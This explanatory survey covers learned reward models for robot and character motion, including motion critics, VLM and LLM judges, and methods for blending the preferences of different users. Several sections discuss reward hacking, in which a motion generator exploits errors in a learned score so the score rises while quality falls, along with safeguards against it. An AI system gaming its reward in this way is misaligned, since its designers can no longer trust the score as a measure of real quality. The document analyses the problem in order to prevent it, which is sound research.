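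| Extra steps | MotionCritic score | Fréchet distance | Correct action | Preferred to original | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.13 | 98% | – | – |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.11 | 98% | 58% | 33% |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.18 | 98% | 72% | 25% |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 92% | – | – |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 88% | 75% | 17% |

Viewers clearly found the movement better after training on the score, although, judging by the rounded percentages, each comparison may rest on as few as 36 pairs. The stages after step 600 are harder to interpret. The Fréchet distance roughly tripled, and more movements showed the wrong action, yet viewers preferred step 800 to step 600 by 67% to 25%.

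The viewers couldn't see the prompts, so a smooth movement could win even if it was the wrong action. MotionCritic doesn't receive the prompt either. The later movements may therefore have looked better while following instructions less well. Wang and colleagues write that training on MotionCritic does not conflict with other key measures, but their example comes from step 600, just before the decline.

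### When the score rises and quality doesn't

A learned score can be written as

$$C(x) = H(x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

where H(x) is the rating people would give movement x and ε(x) is the model's error. Training on C rewards a generator for raising either one. As with the Pong policy that kept the ball in play, the error can be large for behaviour that nobody has judged, so past some point the score may keep rising while quality stays the same or falls. This is *over-optimisation*, a form of reward hacking in which the generator exploits a learned score.

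Wang and colleagues saw this happen when they set no upper limit on the reward. The generator raised its average score by earning inflated scores on a few movements, while its overall performance got worse. MotionCritic may be especially easy to exploit because a slight change to a natural movement can change its score sharply. This sensitivity helps it detect small faults but makes it difficult to optimise against. The researchers advise using MotionCritic to train a generator or to evaluate one, but never both at once, because a generator trained to score well on it would also do well on the test.

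More recent work calls this kind of extra training *reinforcement fine-tuning*. *EasyTune* (2026) rewards a generator for matching its text prompt. It applies the reward at each stage of noise removal, which uses less memory than working back from the finished movement. Its reward model needs no new human judgements. When the model ranks the wrong recordings highest for a description, the system pairs the correct recording with the best-scoring wrong one for training. These pairs teach the model which action fits the words, but not directly which version of the action looks better. The paper includes reward hacking among its failure cases.

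Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *MotionRFT*, extended *EasyTune* with a reward for human preference, learned from MotionPercept, and one for authenticity, learned by telling recordings from generated movement:

$$R = R_{\text{text}} + 0.002\,R_{\text{preference}} + 0.002\,R_{\text{authenticity}} + R_{\text{similarity}}$$

The last term rewards similarity to a recording for the same prompt. The designers still set the weights, which give naturalness a small role. MotionCritic scored the clip that annotators preferred 4.3 points higher on average. If the new preference score has a similar range, that gap would change the reward by less than 0.01, while R_text can vary between −1 and 1.

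The authenticity reward is also weaker than its reported accuracy of 92% suggests. The published precision and recall imply that the test set had almost six recordings for every generated movement. A classifier that labeled everything real would therefore have scored about 85%. The actual classifier mislabeled roughly half of the generated movements as real.

The table shows what fine-tuning did to one generator, MLD. The second column shows how often an automatic matcher ranked the right description first.

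| | Right description first | Fréchet distance | Variety for the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 51% | 0.002 | – |
| MLD before fine-tuning | 50% | 0.450 | 2.27 |
| MLD after *MotionRFT* | 59% | 0.101 | 1.64 |

After fine-tuning, the generated movements matched their descriptions better than the real recordings did. This may be harmless, since a generator can follow a description more closely than a real person did. But further gains on this measure no longer show that the movement is becoming more lifelike. The lower Fréchet distance is better evidence of improvement.

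Five participants evaluated each movement generated for 100 prompts, and *EasyTune*'s movements beat the original generator's on text match, fidelity and coherence. Tan and colleagues take this as confirmation that the improvement is real and not reward hacking. But the test left out the version with the preference and authenticity rewards, so it doesn't show whether those rewards made movement look more natural.

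### Safeguards and their costs

A cap on the score is the simplest safeguard. Wang and colleagues stopped rewarding increases above 12, about the highest score of any HumanAct12 recording. This removes the reward for inflating the score past that point, but also for producing movement better than the best recording. The level of the cap also depends on which recordings are used to set it, since some movements in AMASS scored almost 21.

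Another safeguard keeps the generator close to its original behaviour. A common version subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[R(x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

Here π₀ is the original generator, π is the new one, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. The best solution is

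$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original generator produces two movements equally often, and one scores 4 points higher. The higher-scoring one becomes e² (about 7.4) times as common as the other with β = 2, but only about 1.6 times as common with β = 8. A movement that the original generator never produces has π₀(x) = 0, and its probability stays at zero however high it scores. The penalty therefore keeps out strange exploits, but also any elegant movement that is entirely new.

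The KL term used with MotionCritic is looser because it compares each training step with the previous one. It slows the generator's drift but doesn't limit the total drift. *EasyTune* also mentions LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network unchanged. This restricts how the generator can change, which can help or hurt.

Early stopping ends training when a separate measure starts to get worse. It takes little computation, but it depends on choosing the right measure. In the MotionCritic experiment, the Fréchet distance was lowest at step 400, so stopping there would have preserved the requested actions but missed the movements that viewers liked best.

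Collecting new judgements of the changed generator's movements, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training, would address the cause more directly. Wang and colleagues trained MotionCritic on movements from before the fine-tuning and used the later comparisons only for evaluation. At ten seconds per question, repeating the full MotionPercept survey would take about 51 hours of annotators' time. A smaller survey might be enough, especially if annotators could see the prompt and reject a graceful jump generated from a prompt for a throw.

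## AI models as judges of movement

Collecting human judgements throughout training takes people a lot of time, so some researchers now use AI models instead. In PhySA, Fu and colleagues paid about 85 cents for 50 ratings over 10 million training steps. With an AI judge, researchers can also describe the movement they want in plain language, such as a trot with quick, light steps.

An AI model can judge movement by measuring how closely a picture matches a sentence, rating a clip on a scale, or choosing the better of two clips. For comparisons, some researchers give the model *state logs*, which are tables of numbers from the simulator, instead of clips.

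### Matching a picture to a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a model that had learned from images and their captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers and a sentence into another list of the same length. If the two match, the lists point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

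$$r(s) = \frac{g \cdot x}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert}$$

Here g is the vector for the sentence and x is the vector for a picture of the robot in state s. The reward is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For one task, the sentence was "a humanoid robot kneeling".

Much of the picture, such as the floor and the lighting, is irrelevant to kneeling, so Rocamonde and colleagues added a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot". The difference between the two sentences' lists roughly represents what kneeling adds, and the method partly removes from x whatever is unrelated to that difference. The designer chooses how much to remove, and most intermediate settings worked better than removing nothing or everything.

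The simulated humanoid learned five of eight tasks. It knelt, stood up, raised its arms, did the splits and sat in the lotus position in all 100 test trajectories. It put its hands on its hips in 64%, and never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. One of the researchers counted a trajectory as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. Only the largest publicly available version of CLIP was good enough for these tasks.

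All eight tasks are poses. The reward depends on a single picture, so a robot that crashes to its knees gets the same reward for kneeling as one that lowers itself gently, and starts getting it sooner. This kind of similarity can specify where a movement should end, but very little about how the robot should get there.

### Similarity with written rules

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GROVE*, combined image similarity with a reward that a language model writes as code:

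$$R = \omega_V R_V + \omega_L R_L$$

R_V is the similarity between the body's pose and the instruction. R_L is the written code, which can set precise requirements for joint positions and speeds. The two ω's are weights. If the average similarity falls for eight steps in a row and ends below 0.1, the language model writes new code.

Rendering an image at every step is slow, and simple simulator graphics don't look like the images CLIP learned from. Cui and colleagues therefore trained a small network, Pose2CLIP, to predict directly from joint angles the numbers CLIP would produce for a realistic image of the same pose. Its training data included 1.7 million poses, each rendered from five viewpoints.

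Thirty people rated movements for five instructions, including "conduct the orchestra" and "walking like a model", on scales from 0 to 10.

| Reward | Task completion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity only | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Written code only | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Pose2CLIP similarity only | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Pose2CLIP and code written once | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Pose2CLIP and code rewritten when similarity fell | 7.9 | 6.8 |

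The combination looked more natural than either part alone, while rewriting the code mainly helped complete the task. The full system raised naturalness by about 14% over CLIP similarity alone, less than the 22.2% given in the paper's summary.

Some of the naturalness came from the controller that carried out the policy's commands. It had already learned from recorded human movement, so even a poor reward could produce fairly human-looking motion. Pose2CLIP receives one pose at a time, so any guidance about timing had to come from the written code.

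### A score out of ten

Fu and colleagues tested ratings on a simulated humanoid learning to walk. Their paper, accepted for a workshop at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, keeps appearance and smoothness in separate parts of the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{VLM}} + r_{\text{phys}} + r_{\text{prior}}$$

The task part rewards following a speed command and staying upright. The prior rewards movement that resembles motion capture data. The paper is mainly about the other two parts.

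For the VLM part, the system renders a 12-frame, 0.4-second clip after every 200,000 training steps. GPT-4o rates the clip from 0 to 10 on knee use, the symmetry of the leg swing and control of the body's centre of mass, and gives an overall score. Only the overall score affects the reward. The system averages it with earlier scores, giving the newest a weight of 0.2, then divides the result by 10 and subtracts 0.5.

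The physical part penalises rough movement using measurements from the simulator. After every 2.5 million steps, a program checks whether stability, energy use or total reward has got worse or stopped improving. If so, it changes a penalty, for example by increasing the one for using the knee motors. In two full runs, it made a change at three of eight checks.

### Why jerkier clips scored higher

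Fu and colleagues had four VLMs each score about 100 clips for aesthetics. All four tended to give higher scores to less smooth movement. The correlation between score and joint acceleration ranged from 0.49 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.66. The researchers suggest that the models treat large, energetic movements as confident walking, and small, smooth ones as stiff or hesitant.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the clips came from only two training conditions, one smoother than the other. Suppose two policies have average joint accelerations of 264 and 377, and average scores of 5 and 6. If individual clips vary around those averages by about 50 in acceleration and 0.5 in score, pooling them gives a correlation of 0.53, even if acceleration and score are unrelated within each policy. The VLMs might have scored the second policy higher for another reason, such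 as a longer stride.

Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that AI judges generally give higher scores to jerky movement. Fu and colleagues trained policies to keep the torso upright and swing the arms symmetrically, with no reward for smoothness. In one version, joint acceleration was almost five times as high as with PhySA, yet the average scores were nearly the same, at 5.01 and 4.92. These policies had half as much training, so the comparison is imperfect. But if jerkiness by itself earned high scores, such a large difference in acceleration should have produced a larger difference in scores.

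The VLMs agreed fairly well about which training conditions produced better-looking movement, but their agreement on the overall scores of individual clips was −0.008, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The study also didn't compare their scores with those of human viewers. It therefore gives good reason not to use a VLM's aesthetic score as a proxy for smoothness, but it doesn't establish that people would have preferred the smoother clips.

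### A reward that ignores posture

Fu and colleagues also trained policies on each part of the reward separately. The VLM part alone raised joint acceleration by 136%, while the physical part alone cut it by 29.8%. Because of how the VLM's score enters the reward, the increase is very unlikely to come from the policy learning to produce the energetic movement that the VLM scores highly.

After each query, every step gets the same bonus until the next query, whether the robot stands straight, limps or flails. An averaged score of 6 becomes 0.1, which adds 0.05 to the reward when α is 0.5. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a constant like this can only change the policy's incentive to stay up. Even that effect should be small, since the bonus always lies between −0.25 and 0.25, while the simulation's standard reward for staying up is 5 per step.

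The policy couldn't easily learn the connection over several queries either. The learning algorithm updates the policy about 24 times between queries, each time using a fresh batch of 8,192 steps. Nearly all the steps in a batch carry the same bonus, so nothing in the batch links a higher score to a particular way of moving.

The 136% increase may be real, but its cause is unclear. It could come from the small change in the value of staying up, another difference between the training conditions, or chance variation among the eight runs. When Fu and colleagues compared α = 0.2 with α = 0.8 in the full system, using 30 matched pairs of runs, joint acceleration was nearly identical (1,140 and 1,138). They note that this result applies only to the two parts used together, but the bonus doesn't take posture into account when used alone, either. The 29.8% reduction doesn't have this problem, because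 the physical penalties depend on what the robot does at each step.

### Two seconds of smoother walking

PhySA's main result is a 59.5% reduction in joint acceleration compared with Prompt2Policy, an earlier system that also uses VLM ratings, but it comes from a single training run. Three new runs from scratch gave an average reduction of 7.2%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45). In the main run, the robot stayed up for about 1.9 seconds on average, so the figures provide little evidence about sustained walking.

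The robot moved more smoothly partly by holding most of its joints nearly still. Joint speeds fell by 35%, while torque rose by 6%. Human viewers might well agree with a VLM that gave such a stiff body a low aesthetic score.

The improvement also did not carry over to IsaacLab, another simulator. With the same kind of humanoid, joint acceleration fell by only 2.2%, and by about 1% when the smoothness term was made 50 or 60 times stronger. On a simulated Unitree G1, which differs in both body and simulator, a search through 38 settings reduced joint acceleration by an average of 1.7%. None of these overall reductions was statistically significant. In the first G1 runs, the robot also could never earn the reward for staying up, because the reward required a height of at least 1.1 metres and the G1 stands only 0.79 metres tall.

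To find out why the improvement didn't transfer, Fu and colleagues retrained the humanoid in its original simulator with coarser physics. The simulator normally divides each 0.015-second step into five smaller ones, but they used a timestep of 1/60 of a second and kept the rate at which the policy chose actions the same. Joint acceleration rose almost fivefold, probably because the smaller steps had been averaging out brief spikes when the feet hit the floor. A penalty on squared acceleration would rise almost 25-fold, although the designer's idea of smooth walking had not changed.

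### Choosing between tables of numbers

A reward model that learns from many choices between two clips can guide individual steps, as in Christiano and colleagues' work with human raters. In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced the human raters with a language model and the clips with state logs. They considered models such as GPT-4o too slow, too expensive and too poor at fine detail to judge video.

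For a robot dog on flat ground, the log lists the commanded speed, the body's actual speed, turning rate, height and tilt, and which feet are touching the floor. The prompt explains these variables, describes the desired style and suggests some criteria. GPT-4o mini then compares five pairs of logs at a time. For each pair, it can choose either log, call them equal or say they can't be compared. The prompt encourages it to change its priorities as the robot improves, for example by favouring standing up at first and a particular gait later.

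The reward model is trained as if 15% of the answers were random, compared with 10% in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. It is trained on recent movement, and its output is added to a hand-written reward. It scores each state separately for simple tasks and uses the latest eight states for tasks that depend on timing.

Jian and colleagues commanded the robot to move at 1.5 metres per second and asked for quick or slow steps. The table shows its steps per second under their method, under a reward that Eureka's language model wrote as code, and under the hand-written reward alone.

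| Instruction | *LAPP* | Eureka | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick steps | 4.54 | 3.06 | 2.78 |
| Slow steps | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.78 |

The history of states was important for controlling the robot's stepping rhythm, since foot contact at one instant does not show how often the robot steps. A simpler reward model without that history could not control the rhythm or produce a backflip. In the backflip attempt, the robot rotated only 57 degrees.

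With the full method, the robot dog turned 360 degrees and landed. Its average maximum rotation was 49 degrees with the hand-written reward alone and 53 with Eureka's reward. All three methods helped the robot by first teaching it to jump, sometimes starting it in mid-air, and training it with a lighter body. The language model's choices evidently provided guidance that the formulas lacked. But the test measured rotation, and nobody rated the flip's elegance.

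A training run cost about $2.50 to $3 with GPT-4o mini and $40 to $50 with GPT-4o. Choices therefore cost more than PhySA's ratings, but they gave the policy information about how to move at each step.

### Separate questions for speed, stability and smoothness

*LAPP* still relied on a hand-written reward. *MAPL* reports that *LAPP*'s preferences alone failed to teach a robot dog to walk usefully, and suggests that a single overall choice requires the language model to balance too many things at once. *MAPL* instead uses separate questions about speed, stability and smoothness. The researchers checked GPT-5-mini's answers on 100 pairs of trajectories against an expert-written reward function.

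| Method of asking | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LAPP*'s prompt | 68% | – | – | – |
| One question covering everything | 63% | – | – | – |
| One prompt with three answers | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Separate prompts, asked several times | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

For speed and stability, separate prompts with a majority vote were clearly better than asking for all three answers together. The comparison with the overall questions is less fair, because agreeing with the expert's overall ranking requires the language model to weigh the criteria as the expert does, for example a steadier body against a more accurate speed. Some of its "errors" may reflect different but reasonable priorities.

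*MAPL* trains a score σ for each quality and combines the three scores with weights that the researchers set by hand. On flat ground, speed, stability and smoothness have weights in the ratio 1.5 : 1 : 0.1. On stairs, smoothness gets 0.25, partly to discourage stumbling. The reward is the change in the combined score from one step to the next:

$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

Microsoft Research used the same subtraction for its game character. Here it also cancels any constant in the learned score. Choices between equally long clips cannot determine this constant, which could otherwise make an early fall more or less rewarding. This may partly explain why *MAPL* performed much worse without the subtraction.

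The robot learned to follow speed commands on flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles about as well as with the expert reward, and sometimes better. Removing any one of the three qualities made its performance worse. Yet the prompts resemble a list of reward terms, as detailed instructions to human raters do. The smoothness prompt favours a "smaller overall action difference", which is close to a verbal version of the change-of-action penalty, and a short formula could make the same comparison directly from the log. The language model makes the reward easier to write, but here it doesn't provide an independent measure of natural movement.

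### What frames leave out

A few well-chosen frames can show posture, bent knees and the relative positions of the limbs. They can also show symmetry if they include both sides of the gait cycle. Whether they show rhythm depends on how far apart they are. *TEXEDO* (2026), which generates humanoid movement from text, gives its VLM judges 8 or 16 evenly spaced frames. In a five-second clip, eight frames are about 0.7 seconds apart. A robot taking two steps per second completes more than one step between frames, so a limp could be hard to detect.

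PhySA's frames are 1/30 of a second apart, but the clip lasts only 0.4 seconds. A full stride at a normal walk takes about a second, so the clip contains less than half a stride, which is a poor basis for comparing how the two legs swing.

Acceleration is harder still. With positions x from three successive frames, a simple estimate is

$$a_t = \frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{h^2}$$

where h is the time between frames. Suppose a judge can locate a hand to within 1 centimetre in each frame. In the worst case, the errors in the numerator add up to 4 centimetres. Dividing by (1/30)² multiplies this by 900, so the estimate could be wrong by 36 metres per second squared, nearly four times the acceleration of gravity. More frames per second would show shorter movements but make this kind of error worse, unless the positions also became more precise.

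Video alone also doesn't determine scale. A small robot close to the camera can look much like a large one further away, but the same movement on screen corresponds to a different real speed for each. *QuantiPhy* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well VLMs estimate size, speed and acceleration from video, supplies one of these quantities with each question. Force is even harder to judge, since a light touch and a hard push against a rigid wall can look identical.

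Tests comparing VLM judges with people give mixed results. *RoboWorM* (2026), which evaluates generated videos of robots, used VLMs alongside human raters and found that the models performed poorly on details of space, time and physics. *Unleashing Infinite Motion* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and human raters ranked three generators of robot-dog videos in the same order for naturalness. Both findings can be true, because average scores over many clips can rank three systems correctly even if many individual scores are unreliable. Training on a score is more demanding, since the score may need to show which of two similar steps was better.

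### Giving the judge measurements

One remedy is to give the judge physical measurements as well as video. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that uses a VLM's criticism to revise reward code. The paper also compares the AI ratings of finished gaits with a score calculated from the simulator. The table includes two other methods, Text2Reward and Language2Reward, in which language models write the reward.

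| Gait and method | AI rating out of 5 | Calculated score |
|---|---|---|
| Trot, *ROOT* | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Trot, Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Pace, Text2Reward | 4.39 | 77.5% |
| Pace, Language2Reward | 4.39 | 13.7% |

The AI judges gave similar ratings to gaits whose calculated scores were far apart. The judges weren't necessarily wrong, because the calculated score multiplies survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness. One bad factor can make the score very low, so a robot could have trotted recognisably but scored badly for moving at the wrong speed. Four mediocre factors of 0.56 also give only 9.8%. But a designer who needed all four qualities could not have relied on the ratings, even when the judge had measurements.

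The log also has to include the right measurements. Jian and colleagues' log for flat ground has no joint angles, so a language model reading it can't tell a relaxed knee bend from a stiff one if the body and feet move the same way. They chose the variables by hand, because a long list raises costs and may confuse the model, while a short one may leave out something important.

If the simulator already supplies acceleration or force, a formula can penalise it more consistently and with less compute than an AI judge can. The judge would be more useful for deciding how much a small jolt matters in an otherwise graceful movement. *MAPL* uses hand-set weights for this, and *ROOT*'s comparison doesn't test it separately.

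It therefore makes sense for PhySA to measure smoothness in one part of the reward and judge visible qualities in another, even though its results are weak. To influence posture, the visual judgement would have to affect the reward for particular movements. Fu and colleagues propose scoring each clip or state separately as a next step. Jian and colleagues' reward model already turns choices into rewards for individual steps, but its flat-ground log would have to include joint angles before the model could do this for posture.

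## When people want different styles

A reward model trained on comparisons usually treats every answer as if it came from the same judge. This works well enough if the judges agree about what looks good. If one likes long strides and another likes short ones, the model has to fit both sets of answers with a single reward, and the robot may learn a gait that neither wants.

### One reward for two teachers

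Suppose teacher A's ideal stride is 80 centimetres and teacher B's is 40. They answer the same number of comparisons, and their scores for a stride of L centimetres are

$$u_A = -\left(\frac{L-80}{20}\right)^2, \qquad u_B = -\left(\frac{L-40}{20}\right)^2$$

Between strides of 60 and 80 centimetres, A prefers 80 by 1 point and B prefers 60 by 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A picks 60 in 27% of comparisons and B picks it in 95%, so 60 wins 61% of the pooled answers. By symmetry, 60 beats 40 just as often, while 40 and 80 tie. A reward model fitted to these three strides therefore gives the highest reward to 60 centimetres, which is neither A's nor B's favourite.

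The result changes if both teachers always pick the stride nearer their ideal. For any two strides between 40 and 80 centimetres, A picks the longer and B the shorter, so every comparison is a tie and the pooled reward is flat across that range. The robot's stride then depends on something else, such as an energy penalty or randomness in training.

Even the choice of clips can decide the outcome. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work showing that pooled preferences behave like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many comparisons they win. With strides of 40, 60 and 80 centimetres, the two perfectly consistent teachers produce a three-way tie. Adding a stride of 90 centimetres, which neither wants, puts A's favourite, 80, in first place, although neither teacher has changed their mind. It now wins four of its six comparisons, while 40 and 60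 win three each and 90 wins two.

Averaging is harmless when judges want nearly the same thing, or when they care about qualities that don't conflict, such as quiet feet and a relaxed arm swing. It can also produce a fair compromise. In the example, a 60-centimetre stride loses 1 point with each teacher, while either teacher's favourite loses 4 points with the other. Averaging works badly when people like two distinct movements and the halfway point is worse than both. A leg raised halfway to a goose-step may look wrong to someone who wants a goose-step and to someone who wants an ordinary walk.

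### Disagreement and error

If 85% of answers favour one clip, perhaps everyone prefers it and 15% of the answers were mistakes, or perhaps 15% of the raters prefer the other clip. The pooled data look the same in both cases. Collecting more answers helps average out mistakes, but if the raters' tastes differ, it only measures the split more precisely.

Random slips do fairly little harm to a pooled reward. If raters reverse a share ε of their answers at random, a clip that would have won a share P of comparisons wins

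$$P' = (1-2\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.15, a share of 100% becomes 85% and a share of 60% becomes 57%. The preferred clip still has the larger share, but the model learns a weaker preference.

To distinguish raters' tastes from their mistakes, researchers have to record who gave each answer and repeat some of the questions, as BIRD did with its two raters. Raters should give the same answer again if it reflects their taste, but they probably won't repeat a mistake.

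### A reward model for each teacher

LEMUR keeps the teachers' answers apart. It trains one reward model per teacher, then trains six policies on different mixtures of the learned rewards:

$$r_i = w_i\,\hat r_A + (1-w_i)\,\hat r_B$$

A policy with w near 1 mostly follows teacher A's taste, and one with w near 0 mostly follows B's. All six policies learn from a shared store of experience. After training, each teacher can pick the policy they like best.

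In the human test, two of the researchers acted as teachers for a simulated two-legged cheetah. One wanted fast running and the other calm, low-effort motion. Each compared 200 pairs of short video clips in under half an hour. A policy trained only on the first teacher's choices took long, bounding strides, while a policy trained only on the second teacher's choices moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. LEMUR learned a set of policies from both teachers' choices in a single run, including one that the team describes as a balance between the two styles. The teachers knew the task and the method, so Adikari and colleagues present this as a demonstration that the method can work with people, not as a test of how ordinary users would fare.

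Most of their other evidence comes from programs acting as the teachers. On the cheetah task, one program put 60% of its weight on speed and 40% on saving energy, and the other did the reverse. LEMUR performed nearly as well as policies trained on the teachers' true scores. A single policy made little progress, whether it was trained on pooled answers or on the average of the two reward models.

The researchers blame the averaging of conflicting rewards, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. Averaging these two teachers' preferences gives equal weight to speed and energy, which is an ordinary reward and close to each teacher's own preferences. The single policies also lacked the experience that LEMUR's six policies share, and LEMUR did much worse without that sharing. Finally, LEMUR's result for each teacher was the best of six policies, while the single policies had only one try.

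The team also tried training one policy per teacher and averaging the two networks' parameters, which might take less work to find a compromise. The halfway network scored 820 with teacher A and 498 with teacher B. Networks only a fifth of the way from either original network to the other scored about 2,300 to 2,400 with A and 1,500 with B. Averaging two networks evidently doesn't always produce a gait halfway between theirs.

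A robot that serves one person at a time can switch policies, but one in a hospital corridor has to walk the same way in front of everybody, so someone must choose the trade-off. Adikari and colleagues tested a rule that gives two-thirds of the weight to the less satisfied teacher, though they leave open which trade-off is fair. Suppose one gait scores 10 with teacher A and 2 with teacher B, while another scores 6 and 5. The plain average favours the first gait, 6 to 5.5, but the fairness rule favours the second, 5.3 to 4.7. Both calculations assume that the two teachers' scores are on the same scale. Learning rewards from comparisons doesn't guarantee this, because a more consistent rater produces larger differences in the learned reward.

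### Thirty users in a few groups

Training a reward model for every person becomes impractical when there are many users and each gives only a few answers. Checking the resulting policies is also expensive. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation and clinical evaluation, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, point out. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy for each. It has four steps:

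1. A network learns to predict how the body's state will change at the next step. It uses trajectories from all users but none of their ratings, so mistaken ratings can't affect it.
2. The system assigns each user to whichever reward model best explains that user's ratings of clips as good or bad.
3. Each reward model trains on its own group's ratings, with a small weight on everyone else's so that a very small group doesn't distort it.
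4. The system repeats the second and third steps, then trains a policy on each finished reward model.

In the second step, suppose a user rates two clips good and a third bad. One reward model assigns the clips probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 of being rated "good", so the probability of this user's answers is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34. Another assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, which gives only 0.06, so the user joins the first model's group.

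Users with similar tastes thus share their ratings, and one person's mistakes have less effect. But the 30 users in these tests were all programs, each of which weighted three qualities differently. For a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, these qualities were energy efficiency, steady posture and a regular gait. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

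With five groups, PREC separated the scripted tastes much better than the alternatives, scoring 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.27 for the next best method. With two groups it was only slightly better, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.62. The policies for three or five groups also satisfied users better than a single pooled policy or a separate policy for each user, on average and among the least satisfied 30%. Separate policies did worse because each had only 50 or 100 ratings to learn from. These results largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the ratings to imitate human mistakes.

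Real people's tastes may not fall into such clear groups. The scripted users differed only in how they weighted three fixed measurements, whereas people might disagree about what counts as a regular gait. Someone with unusual taste still has to join the nearest group. The manufacturer also has to choose the number of groups, though it can base this on how many policies it has the resources to check.

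### Five weights for the user to set

PREC fixes the available styles during training. *One Policy, Many Styles* instead trains a single policy that receives the style weights as an input, so a user can change them afterwards. In its main experiment, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid learns to walk with an adversarial motion prior and the reward

$$r = 0.3\,r_{\text{heading}} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k r_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k = 1$$

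The heading term rewards moving in the right direction at the right speed. The other five are style terms, which the researchers score from 0 to 1 as follows.

| Style term | Measurement | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Motor power | 800 watts | 0 watts |
| Arm swing | Rotation speed of the shoulders | 0 radians per second | 3 radians per second |
| Foot clearance | Height of the swinging foot | 0 centimetres | 20 centimetres |
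| Step width | Sideways distance between the feet | 0 centimetres | 40 centimetres |
| Smoothness | Change between successive actions | 2.5 | 0 |

At the start of each episode, the training program draws new weights at random and passes them to the policy. The draws favour mixtures in which one or two reward terms have most of the weight. Over 1.2 billion steps, the policy learns to walk differently under different weights.

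These weights set how much each term counts, not what value it should reach. Users can ask for wider steps, up to 40 centimetres, by raising the weight on step width, but they can't ask for exactly 15. Lowering that weight leaves the width to the other terms and the motion prior rather than requesting narrow steps. Because the weights add up to 1, raising the weight on arm swing always lowers the weight on something else.

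### Where to combine the preferences

The weights can enter the learning process at several points, and the study compares four:

- *At the reward.* The program adds the weighted terms into one number per step and trains as usual.
- *At the advantage.* An advantage is how much better an action turned out than the learner expected. The program calculates one for each term, then adds them up with the weights.
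- *At the loss.* The learning algorithm limits how far one update can change the policy. Here it applies that limit to each term separately before adding the results.
- *At the gradient.* Each term proposes a change to the network. If two proposals pull in opposing directions, the program removes the conflicting part of each before adding them.

The first two would be equivalent if the predictions were exact and nothing were rescaled, since an advantage is a sum of rewards minus a prediction. In practice they behaved differently. The researchers raised one weight at a time from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured the change in that term's score and the average change in the other four. The table gives these changes per unit of weight in two training frameworks, ProtoMotions with the G1 and MimicKit with its own humanoid.

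| Combined at | ProtoMotions: chosen term | ProtoMotions: other terms | MimicKit: chosen term | MimicKit: other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.510 | 0.402 |
| Advantage | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.485 | 0.350 |
| Loss | 0.225 | 0.112 | 0.500 | 0.352 |
| Gradient | 0.233 | 0.114 | – | – |

In ProtoMotions, combining at the reward gave the user the strongest control and the largest side effects. It also kept the robot closer to its commanded heading and speed, with a task score of 0.76 against about 0.4 for the other methods. In MimicKit, the methods gave the user about equal control, and combining at a later stage still reduced the side effects. The study concludes that no method is best everywhere. Some side effects are unavoidable, because raising one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 cuts the total for the other four from 0.95 to 0.05.

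Some controls barely work, which the averages don't show. When the program combined advantages in ProtoMotions, moving the smoothness weight across its whole range changed the smoothness score by less than 0.01. When it combined rewards, the smoothness weight affected smoothness, but it changed the other four terms more than twice as much on average. Someone who turned up "smoothness" might mainly notice that the arms swing less or the feet stay lower.

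### Longer strides or firmer footing

*PCHC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a user trade stride length against resistance to pushes. These two controls are easier to understand than five would be. The policy contains five smaller networks, and the user's setting determines how much each contributes. During training, the method combines preferences at the advantage, which estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average. The table compares the simulated results with those of a conventional policy.

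| Weight on stride / resistance | Average stride | Deviation from path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.79 m | 0.85 m |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 m | 0.51 m |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.67 m | 0.33 m |
| 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.55 m | 0.29 m |
| 0 / 1 | 0.42 m | 0.23 m |
| Conventional policy | 0.59 m | 0.46 m |

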